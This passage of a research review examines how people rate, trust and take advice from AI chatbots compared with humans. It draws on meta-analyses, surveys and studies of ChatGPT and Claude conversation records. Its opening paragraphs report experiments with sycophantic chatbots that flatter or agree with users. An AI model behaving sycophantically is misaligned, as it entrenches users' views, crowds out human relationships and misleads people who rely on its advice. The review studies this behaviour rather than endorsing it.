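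The more sycophantic version moderated people's views less, leaving them about as far apart as when they decided alone. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary model. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot. But Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with outright disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable model with a fawning one. People may like some agreement and find more of it tiresome or useless. They also probably welcome a defence of their conduct in a quarrel more than a defence of their stock-market forecast.

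*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports the idea of a middle level. It compares an ordinary chatbot with an "objective" version, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average ratings for trust (4.26) and satisfaction (4.41), while the objective one scored much lower (3.73 and 3.76). But people's agreement with the statement under discussion shifted further in the negative direction after they talked to the objective chatbot than after they talked to the ordinary one, which suggests that a chatbot can be trusted less and still change people's minds.

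Cheng and colleagues' comparison of human and AI labels separates trust from influence more cleanly, because the replies were identical. When participants thought a human had written a reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher, and they trusted the source's capability 0.56 points more and its morality 1.09 points more. But the label had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. They apparently judged the dispute by the reply's arguments or verdict, while their ratings reflected what they thought of the source. If titles and voices work the same way, the higher ratings they produce may not lead people to take more of the AI's advice.

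Liking an AI could still affect whom people ask. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people took part in a three-week experiment, and most discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. People are usually more inclined to take such matters to friends and family than to an AI. The sycophantic AI narrowed that gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one (d = 0.19). Feeling understood by the AI explained much of the change, but greater certainty did not. People seem to have gone to the AI for something they would normally want from a friend, not because they thought it knew more.

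## What the pooled results of many studies show

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. If the results vary far more than chance would explain, the average can be a poor guide to any particular situation, because it mixes situations in which people behave differently.

Results on AI vary a great deal. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 experiments, with over 119,000 participants, that compared people's acceptance of an AI with their acceptance of a human in the same role. On average, people responded slightly more negatively to the AI (d = −0.15, 95 percent interval −0.22 to −0.08). But a quarter of the results favoured the AI by more than 0.26 standard deviations, and another quarter favoured the human by more than 0.42. Li and colleagues estimate that about 93 percent of the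 variation (I²) reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

### Machines that perform as well as people

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is the pooled comparison closest to CASA's claim. It combined 468 effect sizes from 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine, such as a robot or a chatbot, that did the same task equally well. The partners could differ only in voice and appearance. Unlike the original Stanford experiments, these studies included both kinds of partner, so they can show whether people respond to machines as strongly as to other people.

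Zhou and colleagues sorted the results into 23 kinds of response and averaged each kind separately. The table gives the averages most relevant to advice. Negative figures mean a weaker or less favourable response to the machine.

| Response | Effect size (g) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally | −0.705 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
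| Holding the partner responsible | −0.511 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Rated competence | −0.457 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Rated likeability | −0.352 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Stated trust | −0.109 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Behavioural trust, such as relying on the partner | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Social alignment, including advice taking | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.025 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

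People rated the machines as less competent than humans but relied on them about as much. The evidence for equal reliance is fairly good. Zhou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two possibilities. The data were about 13 times as likely if behavioural trust did not differ between machines and humans as if it did. The ratio was about 19 for social alignment but less than 3 for stated trust, so people may trust humans slightly more.

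People shared much less money with machines than with other people, but their reported satisfaction with an interaction did not differ reliably (g = 0.085). These results don't fit the idea that people disparage machines in what they say but treat them as human in what they do. Zhou and colleagues instead distinguish between instrumental and intrinsic value. People find a capable machine as useful as a capable person, but they care less about treating it well.

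This counts against the strongest version of CASA. If people applied the rules of fairness to machines as fully as they do to each other, they would share as much with machines as with people. The results do not refute the weaker claim that people apply these rules to some extent. In research that Zhou and colleagues cite, people tried to make up for a machine's exclusion from a ball-tossing game, though less than people do for an excluded human.

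The averages for competence and reliance come from different sets of studies, so they do not show that the same people judged a machine less competent and then relied on it anyway. The competence gap was 0.61 when the human and the machine looked different, but 0.17, and not statistically significant, when they looked alike. It was 0.67 for physical machines and 0.23 for virtual ones. The smaller figures are probably a better guide to text chatbots, which have no body to remind people they are machines.

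The result for social alignment is limited evidence about advice taking, because the category also covers matching a partner's movements, adjusting one's distance from the partner and merging one's perspective with the partner's. If people took less advice from machines but matched the machines' movements more, the average could still be close to zero. The studies' results varied only moderately (I² = 33 percent), so large effects in opposite directions are unlikely, but modest ones are possible.

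These averages also do not compare machines with experts. The humans were mostly members of the research team, other participants or characters in written scenarios, and Zhou and colleagues did not separate specialists from laypeople. The included studies date from 2003 to 2024, and none used generative AI. Zhou and colleagues found some studies that did, but excluded them because they did not meet their criteria.

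### What people say, intend and do

A similar pattern appears in customer service. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 studies that compared human staff with robots, chatbots or algorithms. They report correlations (r), which can be converted to standard deviations with the formula d = 2r / √(1 − r²) if the two groups are the same size. The correlations are corrected for unreliable measurement, which makes them somewhat larger than the raw results.

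| Customers' response | r | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the agent seems | −0.380 | −0.82 |
| How warm it seems | −0.227 | −0.47 |
| How competent it seems | −0.135 | −0.27 |
| Overall opinion of the agent | −0.193 | −0.39 |
| Overall opinion of the company | −0.074 | −0.15 |
| Intentions towards the agent | −0.217 | −0.44 |
| Intentions towards the company | −0.120 | −0.24 |
| Actual behaviour (three kinds) | −0.014 to −0.038 | −0.03 to −0.08 |

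Customers thought less of the machines than of human staff and said they were less inclined to use them, but they hardly behaved differently with the two. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that people choose machines, or buy from them, as if they were dealing with human staff.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Only 92 of the 943 effect sizes measured behaviour, and only eight of those concerned chatbots. For the two kinds of behaviour with the most data, the 95 percent intervals extend to about r = −0.12, past the disadvantage of 0.1 that Gelbrich and colleagues set as the limit for counting a machine as equivalent to a human. A purchase also depends on the price and whether the customer needs the product, which can hide a modest difference between the effects of human and machine recommendations.

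Li and colleagues found no such gap between attitudes (d = −0.122) and behaviour (d = −0.174), probably because they counted people's stated intentions to use an AI as behaviour. In Gelbrich and colleagues' data, intentions resemble ratings much more than actions. Also, 280 of Li and colleagues' 287 effect sizes came from hypothetical scenarios, whereas about 30 percent of the studies in Gelbrich and colleagues' collection involved real interactions.

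People seem to judge machines more harshly when they only imagine an interaction than when they have one. Zhou and colleagues compared how much rapport, empathy and attention to their needs people saw in human and machine partners. When people only imagined the interaction, machines scored 0.71 standard deviations lower than humans. When the interaction took place, or seemed to, there was no reliable difference (g = 0.08). *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average preference for humans of 0.21 standard deviations. The preference was smaller in more realistic studies.

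Experiments that put different labels on the same advice may exaggerate how much an AI label would put off someone actually using a chatbot, because many of these experiments relied on imagined situations.

People can also be wrong about their own behaviour. A thesis by Poirier (2025) pooled 472 effect sizes from 125 studies of recommendation software, such as programs that suggest products in online shops. The studies compared the software with no help, a human expert or a non-expert. Shoppers who used it tended to underestimate how much effort they had put into deciding. Such errors are a reason to prefer records of what people did over their own accounts, although this finding concerns effort rather than whose advice people accept.

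### Judging advice and having to act on it

One meta-analysis, *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking* by Jin, Yang and colleagues, seems to find nearly the reverse. It distinguishes between bystanders, who only evaluate what a human or an AI has produced, and deciders, who must choose whether to accept a recommendation. According to the abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing Special Issue* on generative AI, bystanders had no significant preference, but deciders generally preferred human advice.

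The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes the preference for human advice as strong among people who must decide whether to act on it, but gives no figure. For example, people are more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommends, because they expect empathy and feel more trust, but they rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to act on it. The woman with the mole might therefore hesitate over a chatbot's reply that her sister, reading over her shoulder, finds sensible.

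The finding about bystanders conflicts less with the other meta-analyses than it seems to, because Jin and colleagues' bystanders rated the content, while Zhou and colleagues and Gelbrich and colleagues mostly pooled ratings of the partner. As the experiments on legal advice suggested, people can like a chatbot's text without thinking highly of the chatbot as a source.

The finding about deciders is harder to reconcile with equal behavioural trust. One possible explanation is that choosing between advisors differs from being influenced by one. Someone who slightly prefers humans may pick the human every time she has a choice, yet change her answer almost as much after advice from an AI as after advice from a human. Zhou and colleagues' category of social alignment covers only the influence of advice, not the choice of advisor.

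The stakes probably differ too. Jin and colleagues found that the preference for humans weakened when a decision felt psychologically distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance. Many of the tasks that Zhou and colleagues pooled, such as economic games with a stranger, matter little to participants once the session ends. If so, the two results are compatible, because people could be indifferent between human and machine in the laboratory and still prefer a human when their own health is at risk.

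Differences in how studies measure acceptance of advice could also explain part of the conflict. Gelbrich and colleagues found that people's intentions favoured human staff, though their behaviour hardly did. If Jin and colleagues' deciders mostly stated what they would do, their preference for humans resembles those intentions. Finally, Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which both partners performed equally well. Where researchers do not ensure equal performance, people may prefer the human because they expect better advice.

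### Roles that call for expertise

None of these averages directly compares an AI with an expert, but Gelbrich and colleagues come close by recording whether each role required a high level of qualification. This made a clear difference for algorithms. Their model predicts a disadvantage of about 0.16 standard deviations compared with humans in roles that required little expertise, and their estimate of the effect of expertise implies a disadvantage of about 0.46 in roles that required a lot. People seem to mind an algorithm more when it replaces a qualified person.

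Gelbrich and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are inflexible because they rely on past data. That may apply less to chatbots, which can respond to the details of an unusual case. The estimated effect of expertise for chatbots was close to zero, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be large in either direction. The search for studies ended in June 2023, so the result is also weak evidence of how people regard today's chatbots in such roles.

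In Li and colleagues' analysis, acceptance of AI was 0.48 standard deviations higher when people thought it more capable than humans at the task, and 0.34 lower when it carried out a decision instead of giving advice they were free to reject. Both results fit the idea that people want an accurate source but also want to make the final decision. A patient who defers to a surgeon gives up some of that control, so a preference for advice that people can ignore is weak evidence of deference.

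People were also more accepting of general-purpose AI than of AI that specialised in one field, by 0.28 standard deviations. This is odd if people treat AI as an expert, since specialists usually have more authority, and the Stanford group found that a television set seemed better to people when it was labelled a specialist. But the studies always compared the AI with a human, and a medical AI may have been compared with a doctor while a general chatbot was compared with someone less impressive. Li and colleagues did not record whether the human was an expert. The difference was also close to zero (0.06) before they adjusted for other features of the studies.

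Li and colleagues found that people accept AI less for moral decisions (by 0.20) and for tasks involving sensitive personal information (by 0.23). They also cite a meta-analysis in which Qin and colleagues attribute the field's conflicting results to people's beliefs about how capable the AI is and how much the task needs to be tailored to the person. For medical advice, both perceived capability and the perceived need for tailoring are often high.

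Research on advice between people offers a rough benchmark for deference. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* covers 129 datasets from judge-advisor experiments with 17,296 people. Participants moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. Nothing else about the samples or tasks independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice.

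By this standard, the 45 percent weight that Logg and colleagues found for an algorithm's advice is close to that for a well-regarded human's, though weights from different tasks are only loosely comparable. The benchmark also shows that people seldom accept everything said by someone they treat as an expert. On average, they kept about half of their original opinion even when they had reason to think the advice was good.

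### Whether humanlike features help

Li and colleagues found that acceptance of machines' advice was 0.38 standard deviations lower when the machines had humanlike looks or language. If people accepted advice from machines because the machines seemed human, acceptance should have been higher. However, only 18 of the 287 effect sizes involved such features, and the effect was smaller and not statistically significant before Li and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies.

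Treating looks and language as one feature may also hide opposite effects. Gelbrich and colleagues found that a name helped both robots and chatbots. Named chatbots did about as well as human staff (predicted correlation −0.010). A humanlike appearance helped robots but hurt chatbots, and chatbots with moderately humanlike pictures, such as cartoon characters, did worst. Gelbrich and colleagues suggest a plain icon is enough for a chatbot, because a face distracts from the conversation.

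The American Marketing Association nevertheless recommends giving AI empathetic language and a natural voice, especially in health care and personal counselling. Neither of the other analyses directly contradicts this, since both mix many kinds of task and response. A worried patient might like a chatbot more if it had a soothing voice, but the same voice might irritate someone checking a bank balance.

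*The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) addresses the question for text chatbots. Comparing more and less humanlike chatbots can test which cues produce a social response, but it cannot show whether people treat the chatbot as they would a person. Gelbrich and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier meta-analyses that lacked a human comparison. Giving a chatbot a name may improve people's response to it, but people also respond better to human staff who use a personal touch, so the gap between chatbots and human staff may not change.

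In some situations, people prefer a machine because it is not a person. When the subject was embarrassing, customers responded more favourably to chatbots than to human staff, with a predicted correlation of 0.281 (a d of about 0.59). Gelbrich and colleagues attribute this to customers' belief that a chatbot has no opinions and cannot judge anyone. If someone asks a chatbot about a rash for this reason, she is choosing it because it differs from a doctor, not treating it as one.

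Gelbrich and colleagues therefore propose that machines have a "social presence" and an "automated presence" at the same time, and that either can improve or worsen people's responses to them. The idea combines CASA with something like the machine heuristic. It fits their results well, partly because they developed it to explain them. It still needs a test in which researchers predict beforehand which kind of presence will matter.

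### A shrinking preference for humans

The preference for humans seems to be weakening. Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI rose by about 0.02 standard deviations with each year of publication. Gelbrich and colleagues found that chatbots and algorithms had come closer to human staff in more recent studies, though robots had not. In the results Zehnle and colleagues pooled, the preference had almost disappeared in the most recent years, and judgments of competence and performance had changed the most.

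Machines have improved, so these trends could appear even if people still judge machines by the same standards. Research methods may also have changed, and more realistic studies tend to find a smaller preference for humans. The three analyses cover similar research on consumers and probably share many studies, so they are not independent.

Despite this trend, customers still respond less favourably to AI on average. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) found this in *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, which pooled 468 effect sizes from 82,751 people. They attribute it to a bias resembling prejudice against a social group. But their analysis includes cases where a company introduced AI into a process as well as cases where AI replaced a person. Customers who dislike such a change may dislike change itself, or may have liked the old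 process.

Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, offers the simpler explanation that customers respond less favourably to machines partly because they are less used to dealing with them. If so, the preference for humans should keep shrinking as people gain experience. If Heyselaar's novelty explanation is right, experience should also weaken people's social responses. Both explanations could be right, in which case people who have used chatbots for years may be less polite to them and more willing to take their advice.

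## Surveys and records of how people use AI for advice

In surveys, many people say they want an AI to give them information and leave the judgment to them, but records of conversations show that chatbot users often ask what they should do.

### Information from an AI, recommendations from a human

Wiesenfeld and Nov (2026), in *Autonomy or Guidance*, asked laypeople how an advisor should behave in a health scenario and a financial one. They compared four kinds of advice, based on moral debates about whether good outcomes matter more than a person's freedom to choose. Two kinds put the outcome first. Of the other two, "complete agency" gave people only information, and "guided agency" added a recommendation.

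Participants rejected the kinds of advice that restricted their autonomy. They wanted a recommendation from a human expert but only information from an AI, a finding summarized in the title of a blog post about the study, *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*. People go to experts largely for recommendations, so this is evidence that they do not want an AI in that role. But it may not be evidence that they think an AI's recommendations are bad. Someone could expect excellent advice from a machine and still think that machines should not steer people.

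People also become warier of an AI as it gets more power to act. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants judged several AI advisors, then considered the same advisors for tasks that gave the AI more autonomy. More of them chose not to use any advisor for those tasks. Yet Wiesenfeld and Nov point out that many people already use AI agents that make decisions for them.

Castelo and colleagues had earlier found that people avoid algorithms more on subjective tasks than on objective ones. Wiesenfeld and Nov distinguish between facts and judgments within a single task. For example, someone choosing a pension needs to know the fees, which are facts, and how much risk to accept, which is a judgment. On their account, she would want only the facts from an AI but both from a human expert.

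Stated preferences roughly fit the earlier finding. In Osborne and Bailey's survey of ten topics, people preferred human advice on average (d = 0.74). This preference was strongest for dating, followed by personal development, and both topics are highly subjective. But people also preferred human advice on law and health, where many questions have factual answers.

The task may matter partly because it changes how people see the human expert. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a study with a health scenario and a financial scenario. In the financial one, people decided whether to move their investments towards renewable energy immediately or wait a year. In both scenarios, people moved further towards a human expert's advice than towards an AI's. The human expert had more influence in the health scenario than in the financial one,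 while the AI had about the same influence in both. People may therefore resist medical AI mainly because they think highly of doctors.

The divide between facts and judgments describes whom people say they would rather ask, but it is a poor guide to whose answers they prefer when they don't know the author. On moral dilemmas, which call for judgment, the laypeople in Meincke and colleagues' pilot study chose the AI's answer over the columnist's 59.6 percent of the time. The business students had no clear preference, choosing the AI's answer 51.3 percent of the time.

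### Trust in financial advisors and use of AI

Americans say they trust financial advisors far more than AI. Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* describes a survey by the polling company Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones. In it, 79 percent of adults had at least some confidence in financial advisors, and about a quarter had a great deal. Fewer than 30 percent had at least some confidence in AI for financial guidance, and 3 percent had a great deal.

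However, people do not always go to the source they trust most. About three quarters of Americans had looked for financial guidance in the previous year. Of these, 73 percent did their own research online, 35 percent asked family, 32 percent went to a professional, 23 percent asked friends and 18 percent used AI. Many more people trusted financial advisors than consulted one, probably because advisors cost money and an online search does not. Someone may likewise ask a chatbot about her pension to save money, without regarding it as an expert.

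David Chubak, who runs wealth management at Edward Jones, said that people ask AI "tactical" questions, such as how a retirement account works, and take their anxieties and larger goals to a human advisor. Wiesenfeld and Nov found a similar preference. But Edward Jones sells advisors' services, so it has an interest in promoting Chubak's claim.

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial advice vary widely. In a survey by Addition Wealth, a financial guidance company, 21 percent of respondents used AI for their finances and 14 percent fully trusted it with financial decisions, according to PLANADVISER's *While Clients May Be Using AI, They Still Want Human Support*. Blumberg (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, cites a 2025 survey in which more than half of Americans said they had asked AI for financial advice, while about 40 percent had worked with a human advisor. The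 wording of the survey questions probably explains much of the gap. Someone who once asked a chatbot what an index fund is could truthfully say she has asked AI for financial advice but might not say she uses it for her finances.

A survey can also collect the questions people would ask. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had a representative sample of adults write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated the lifetime outcomes of people who followed two language models' answers. Blumberg reports that requests from women and from people who knew less about finance led to advice that would leave them with less wealth. These simulations show how much the advice could matter, but they assume that people follow it.

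### What people ask chatbots

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated system to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80 percent. Practical guidance, which included tutoring, instructions and health tips, was the largest of the three at about 28 percent. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only about 2 percent.

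The same project sorted messages by what the user wanted. In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49 percent of messages were "asking", 40 percent were "doing", such as requests to draft a text, and 11 percent were neither. OpenAI concludes that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. But "asking" includes requests for facts as well as advice. A message from the woman with the mole would count as "asking" if she wanted to know whether to see a doctor, and also if she only wanted the clinic's opening hours.

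Other studies have used narrower definitions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026. It counts only those in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, and excludes requests for objective information or general opinions. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) uses a still narrower definition, counting only requests for advice or recommendations suited to the user's stated preferences. It found 16,447 of these among 1.77 million opening messages.

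| Record | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | Asking for information or advice | 49% |
| ChatGPT messages | Practical guidance, including tutoring | 28% |
| ChatGPT conversations | How-to advice | 8.5% |
| Claude conversations | Asking what to do in one's own life | 6% |
| Opening messages in public collections | Asking for advice that fits stated preferences | 0.9% |

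Advice can therefore make up almost half of use or less than one percent, depending mostly on the definition. The share also varies with the source of the conversations. *How2Everything* (2026) applied the same categories to two public collections of chatbot conversations, and how-to advice made up 5.5 percent of one and 3.4 percent of the other, compared with 8.5 percent for ChatGPT. These collections came from chatbots open to anyone online, whose users may differ from ChatGPT's.

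Even the smaller shares represent many people asking for judgments. In Anthropic's sample, 27 percent of guidance requests concerned health and wellness, 26 percent careers, 12 percent relationships and 11 percent personal finance. They included questions about medication doses, infant care and credit card debt.

*Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) examines 1,367 conversations with legal content. Users sought practical or personal guidance in 71 percent of them. They asked about their rights and options in 62.5 percent of conversations and for information or an explanation in 36.6 percent, and some conversations included both kinds of request. Immigration was the most common topic.

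This seems to only partly contradict the stated preference for information alone, because the category of rights and options includes requests for both information and recommendations. A tenant who asks what she can do about a broken boiler may want a list of options, which is what Wiesenfeld and Nov's participants said an AI should provide. If she asks whether she should withhold the rent, she wants a recommendation.

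The conversations also reveal little about what people did with the advice. The legal ones contained a median of two messages from the user, so many people left soon after getting an answer. They may have followed it, ignored it or taken it to a lawyer. In Anthropic's sample, people pushed back against Claude in 21 percent of conversations about relationships and in 15 percent on average in other areas. This is some evidence against uncritical deference, but people who didn't push back did not necessarily agree.

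### Calling the model an authority

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for deference more directly in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They mainly studied whether using AI could distort people's beliefs, values or actions, and as part of this they measured "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. At the lowest level, "none", the user treats the AI as a tool or a peer. The rates below come from a summary by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work.

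| Level | Example of what a user might write | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | "you're the expert on this" | about 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | "you know better than me" | about 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | about 1 in 3,900 |

Together these come to about 0.6 percent of conversations. Many conversations with Claude are about software, so the rate among people who want personal advice is probably higher. But even if every case had come from the 6 percent of conversations that seek personal guidance, only about one in ten of those would have qualified. (The two figures come from different months, so this is only a rough limit.)

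The mild level, deferring to the AI in a particular field, is closest to how people treat a human expert. Very few patients tell a doctor that they submit completely to her wisdom. In many of the severe cases, users called the AI "Master" or something similar, sometimes in role-play, which may be why severe cases were more common than moderate ones. Sharma and colleagues grouped 539 moderate and severe conversations by the AI's role, and users most often cast it as an expert, mentor or advisor. The second most common group was misclassified conversations, in which users placed themselves above the AI and made it call them "Master".

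The mild rate is also the hardest to trust. Sharma and colleagues had a language model rate the conversations, and in a test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But this counts the two as agreeing even when one chose "none" and the other chose "mild". They also screened out purely technical conversations at the start, so a programmer who accepted Claude's code without checking it might not appear in the figures.

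People can defer to an expert without saying so. A woman who asks Claude about a mole might read the answer and call a clinic as it advised, and the transcript would not show that she had deferred to it. Another user might write "you're the expert" out of politeness or irritation and then ignore the advice.

Users handed over decisions much more often than they called the AI an authority. Sharma and colleagues found 13,172 conversations with a moderate or severe risk that users were delegating actions that depended on their own values, about 24 times the number they grouped by authority role. These users typically asked what to do or say, often in a personal relationship, and accepted the reply with a word such as "perfect". People seem able to let a chatbot write a difficult message to an ex-partner without thinking it wiser than they are, and may do so because they find such messages hard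 to write.

Some users returned to say that they had sent messages Claude drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018 percent of conversations that users had acted against their own values. They consider this a minimum, since most people have no reason to return to a chatbot to report a regret. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a study that followed users for longer, reports that people did follow such advice but that their well-being did not improve.

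These patterns may be becoming more common. Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have become more willing to rely on Claude as they grew more familiar with it. But the people who leave ratings may also have changed, and better models may have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, which would make risky conversations a larger share of those rated.

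The analysis also treats each conversation separately. Fabes and colleagues argue that a chatbot with a memory adapts to its user, so after 500 conversations she is responding to a different chatbot from the one she started with. A user who trusts a chatbot after months of good answers may no longer mention its expertise, and a single transcript would not show how that trust developed.

### How heavy users describe their chatbots

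Researchers have also asked users what their chatbot is to them. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 103 users of Replika, a companion app, who all spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. Participants ranked 16 possible roles for the chatbot by importance. The table gives the average ranks for eight of these roles, with 1 being the most important.

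| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Tool | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Advisor | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Tutor | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Health coach | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Therapist | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| Friend | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Human | 11.2 | 7.3 |

"Advisor" ranked high in both groups, but ChatGPT users placed it behind "assistant" and "tool". They ranked health coach and therapist, roles that people often pay professionals to fill, much lower. The list did not include "expert", and an advisor can be anyone from a financial professional to a sensible friend, so the ranking does not show how much authority users gave the chatbot.

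ChatGPT and Replika users differed greatly in how much of a mind they saw in their chatbot (d = 1.14) and in how much they trusted it emotionally (d = 1.15), but they trusted its performance almost equally, with average ratings of 4.49 for ChatGPT and 4.54 for Replika. People can evidently see a chatbot as much more like a person without thinking it more competent. This agrees with Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people who attributed feelings to ChatGPT did not follow its advice more. The two performance ratings are only loosely comparable, though, because good performance may mean accurate answers to a ChatGPT user and good company to a Replika user.

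Manoli and colleagues also interviewed 30 of the users, half from each group. Some used the chatbots in unexpected ways, with Replika helping them write and ChatGPT serving as an emotional confidant. Many formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities, a tension that Manoli and colleagues call "bounded personhood". These users knew about their attachment and struggled to reconcile it with what they believed, which looks much less mindless than the behavior of the programmers in the original politeness experiments, who did not notice that they were being polite.

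Interviews can reveal such conflicts better than questionnaires or transcripts. But the people interviewed here were heavy users who had volunteered to talk about their chatbots, so their accounts cannot show how common the conflicts are.

### Other reasons to ask a chatbot

People may ask a chatbot for advice because they see it as an expert, but they often have simpler reasons. Some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not find or afford a professional. In Anthropic's sample, 22 percent of people who wanted guidance mentioned also seeking help from other sources, such as family, friends, professionals or websites. Anthropic notes that transcripts cannot show whom people would have asked without Claude, or whether Claude changed their minds.

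In the experiment on donations in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the language model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors, even though conversations with the model were about a minute shorter. People might prefer the model's advice partly because there was more of it.

Embarrassment also affects whether people prefer advice from an AI. MIT Sloan describes an experiment in which 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. For some, the cause was beyond their control, such as medical bills, and for others it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Across this and two other experiments, most people preferred a human advisor to an equally competent AI and would pay more for one, but they preferred the AI when they would have to reveal something embarrassing. They also preferred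 the AI when the researchers described it as more competent than the human. People can therefore prefer an AI because they believe it is more competent or because they want to avoid embarrassment, without responding to it socially.

To separate these reasons, researchers need to vary people's access to advice and see what they do. *Directional AI Advice* describes a large experiment of this kind at a Chinese hospital, where researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. In these conversations, the chatbot routinely cautioned patients against using medications. The conversations alone could not show whether the chatbot affected the visit, but the researchers can find out by comparing patients who had access with those who did not. To find out whether patients were responding to the chatbot as a social actor, the researchers would also need a group that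 read the same cautions in a leaflet.
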